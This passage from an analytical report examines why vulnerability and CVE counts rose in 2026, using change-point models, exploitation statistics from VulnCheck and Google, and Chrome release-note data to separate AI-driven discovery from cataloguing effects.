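Vulnerability counts rose similarly for makers of business software. Business Standard (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July 2026, up from 309 in July 2025, and that Microsoft disclosed 642, nearly five times as many as a year earlier. Clubic gives a count of 622 for the same Microsoft release. SANS, a security training organisation, reminded administrators facing the July updates that they still owned the same number of Microsoft products.

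### More cataloguing

If AI searches were flooding the whole CVE system, most numbering authorities should be publishing records faster. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* tested this by looking for a change point, a month in which the growth rate shifted. The model is:

**log(expected records in month t) = a + b × t + c × (months since the change point)**

The last term is zero before the change point. If *b* is 0.01, the number of records grows by about 1% a month, or 13% a year. If *c* is 0.02, growth after the change point rises to about 3% a month, or 43% a year. Actual monthly counts vary randomly around the expected number, following a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts. The analysts chose between versions of the model using a criterion that penalises extra parameters, so that the model wouldn't include a change point for every bump.

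Growth in the CVE list as a whole sped up in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Of the 100 most prolific authorities, 24 had accelerated in the previous 18 months. Others had held steady or slowed, and some, such as VulnCheck, had been accelerating since they started publishing.

Empirical Security's explanation is that people do the cataloguing. They argue over whether a report deserves a record, and an authority with limited staff can publish only so many records. This fits Anthropic's dashboard, where thousands of reported flaws had led to 230 CVE records. It also means counts could keep rising after the search for flaws slows, as authorities work through the backlog.

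The analysis has some weaknesses. The model assumes exponential growth, which can't last, and some authorities publish quarterly or irregularly. Testing 100 series will produce a few false change points by chance. The article appears to date from about June 2026, before the two months in which disclosures passed 10,000, so repeating the analysis today might well give more than 24.

The growth is also uneven across vendors. Greig (2026), a news report on Google's analysis, notes that a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, account for many of the year's disclosures. A general rise in the CVE list is therefore weak evidence about any particular AI product.

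More AI vendors may also start cataloguing vulnerabilities. Many had no disclosure channel in 2025, and Piao and colleagues found that vendors were slow to update their policies after researchers described a new kind of AI flaw. A vendor that opens a channel in 2026 could go from no vulnerability records to dozens without any change to its code.

Forecasts based on past growth did poorly in 2026. In February, FIRST's median forecast for the year was about 59,000 CVE records, with a 90% range from about 30,000 to 118,000. In late September, Greig reported a projection of 96,000, which the CVE list passed by mid-November. The true total is inside FIRST's range, but that range was wide enough to include a sharp fall from 2025.

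Kaspersky found that most of the quarter's write-ups of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint were AI-generated fakes, with polished code for flaws that didn't exist. These were articles rather than CVE records, but authorities of last resort assign CVE numbers with little checking, so some fakes could end up in the counts.

### Exploitation in 2026

VulnCheck's and Google's findings about attacks seem to conflict. In VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that people found with AI. Google's analysts, however, found that exploitation had risen sharply, with 141 exploited flaws in eight months compared with 127 in all of 2025.

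VulnCheck's figure is a share of the flaws found with AI, while Google's is a count of exploited flaws, however they were found, so both can be right. Google's monthly average rose from 10.6 to 17.6, a ratio of 1.67. If each exploited flaw were an independent event, the 95% range for that ratio would be about 1.3 to 2.1, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the rise. But exploits tend to cluster, and IT Pro quotes the analysts' warning that one campaign or a vendor's release schedule can sway a month's count.

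Disclosures rose even faster than exploitation. Attackers exploited about 0.26% of the flaws disclosed in 2025 and 0.23% of those disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. The second figure will probably rise, because attackers have had less time to use the newer flaws. The average flaw is about as likely to be exploited as before, but there are many more flaws, so defenders face more attacks.

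VulnCheck's 1.3% is nearly six times Google's 0.23%, but the two firms gather evidence of exploitation differently, so the ratio isn't reliable evidence that attackers prefer flaws found with AI. Attackers may still prefer them. Half of the flaws that Google's analysts identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The analysts attribute much of the difference to researchers pointing AI agents at critical systems, which attackers also like to target.

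In one such case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and a group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure. The analysts suspect that attackers use AI to study patches and announcements and build attacks on flaws that are already public. Exploitation of flaws unknown to the vendor rose much less, from 8 a month to 11. If the analysts are right, a rising fix count puts users who install updates late at some risk.

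Reports differ on whether CISA's known-exploited list shows a rise. Business Standard reported no rise by late July, while AhnLab's *Attack Technique Trend Report for Q2 2026* counts 75 additions in the second quarter, about 27% more than a year earlier. They could both be right if there were few additions in the first quarter. CISA's list records when each flaw was added, and many of the added flaws are old, whereas Google's count covers flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the period.

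Attacks on AI software remain rare. Google's analysts could confirm exploitation of only a handful of the 2,076 flaws, including two in Langflow and one in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different models. They had seen no attack on AI infrastructure that exploited a flaw before it was disclosed. Attackers may exploit more of the flaws later, but so far the rise in AI vulnerability counts mainly reflects more discoveries.

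### What public records reveal about the rise

Anyone comparing a 2025 version of a product with a 2026 version has to correct for who searched, how hard they searched and how old the flaws were. Public records hold some of this information:

| Fact | Chrome's release notes | CVE records in general |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the flaw | Yes, a person or company | Often, but credit is optional |
| Whether AI helped | Only if the finder's credit mentions it | No standard label |
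| When the finder reported it | Yes | Rarely |
| How much effort the search took | No | No |
| When the flaw entered the code | No | Sometimes, if the first affected version is accurate |

Chrome's notes are unusually informative. The list for Chrome 151 includes 78 flaws rated critical or high. Google reported 74 of them, and 66 of the 78 were reported between 14 May and 14 June. Outsiders can therefore see that there was a burst of searching and that Google did most of it. But "Reported by Google" doesn't show whether an engineer, a fuzzer or a model found the flaw. One outside finder shared credit with OpenAI's Codex Security, an AI tool. Researchers have to search free text like this to count AI-found flaws.

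The date a flaw was reported gives only its minimum age. One flaw in the Chrome 151 list, which leaked information through the autofill feature, has a 2026 CVE number, but Google reported it in August 2021. It had therefore been in the code for nearly five years, if not longer, when the fix came out.

Google's system records when each bug entered the code, so the company could publish flaw ages. Outsiders can often work out a flaw's age in open-source programs such as Chrome, PyTorch or vLLM by finding the lines that a patch changed and checking when a developer added them. This takes time and sometimes gives the wrong answer, because a flaw may depend on several changes made years apart. Outsiders can't work out the age of a flaw in a hosted assistant.

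Flaw ages allow a much better comparison. Suppose a program had 15 fixes in 2025 and 150 in 2026, and somebody traces when each flaw entered the code:

| Year the flaw entered the code | Fixed in 2025 | Fixed in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 10 | 112 | 122 |
| 2025 | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| 2026 | – | 20 | 20 |

Fixes rose tenfold, but the developers introduced about as many known flaws in 2026 as in 2025. The 2026 search covered code from both years, which removes most of the effect of better tools from this comparison. The count of flaws introduced in 2026 may still grow, and a fair comparison would also divide each year's count by the amount of code written that year.

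Search effort is the hardest factor to estimate. Google doesn't publish how many times its models have read Chrome's code or how much computing power they used, and the number of reports can't be used to measure effort because it also depends on how many flaws there were to find. Counting only outsiders' reports would exclude Google's own searches, but many outsiders now use AI too. A vendor could solve much of this problem by running its 2026 tools on its 2025 version and publishing both results.
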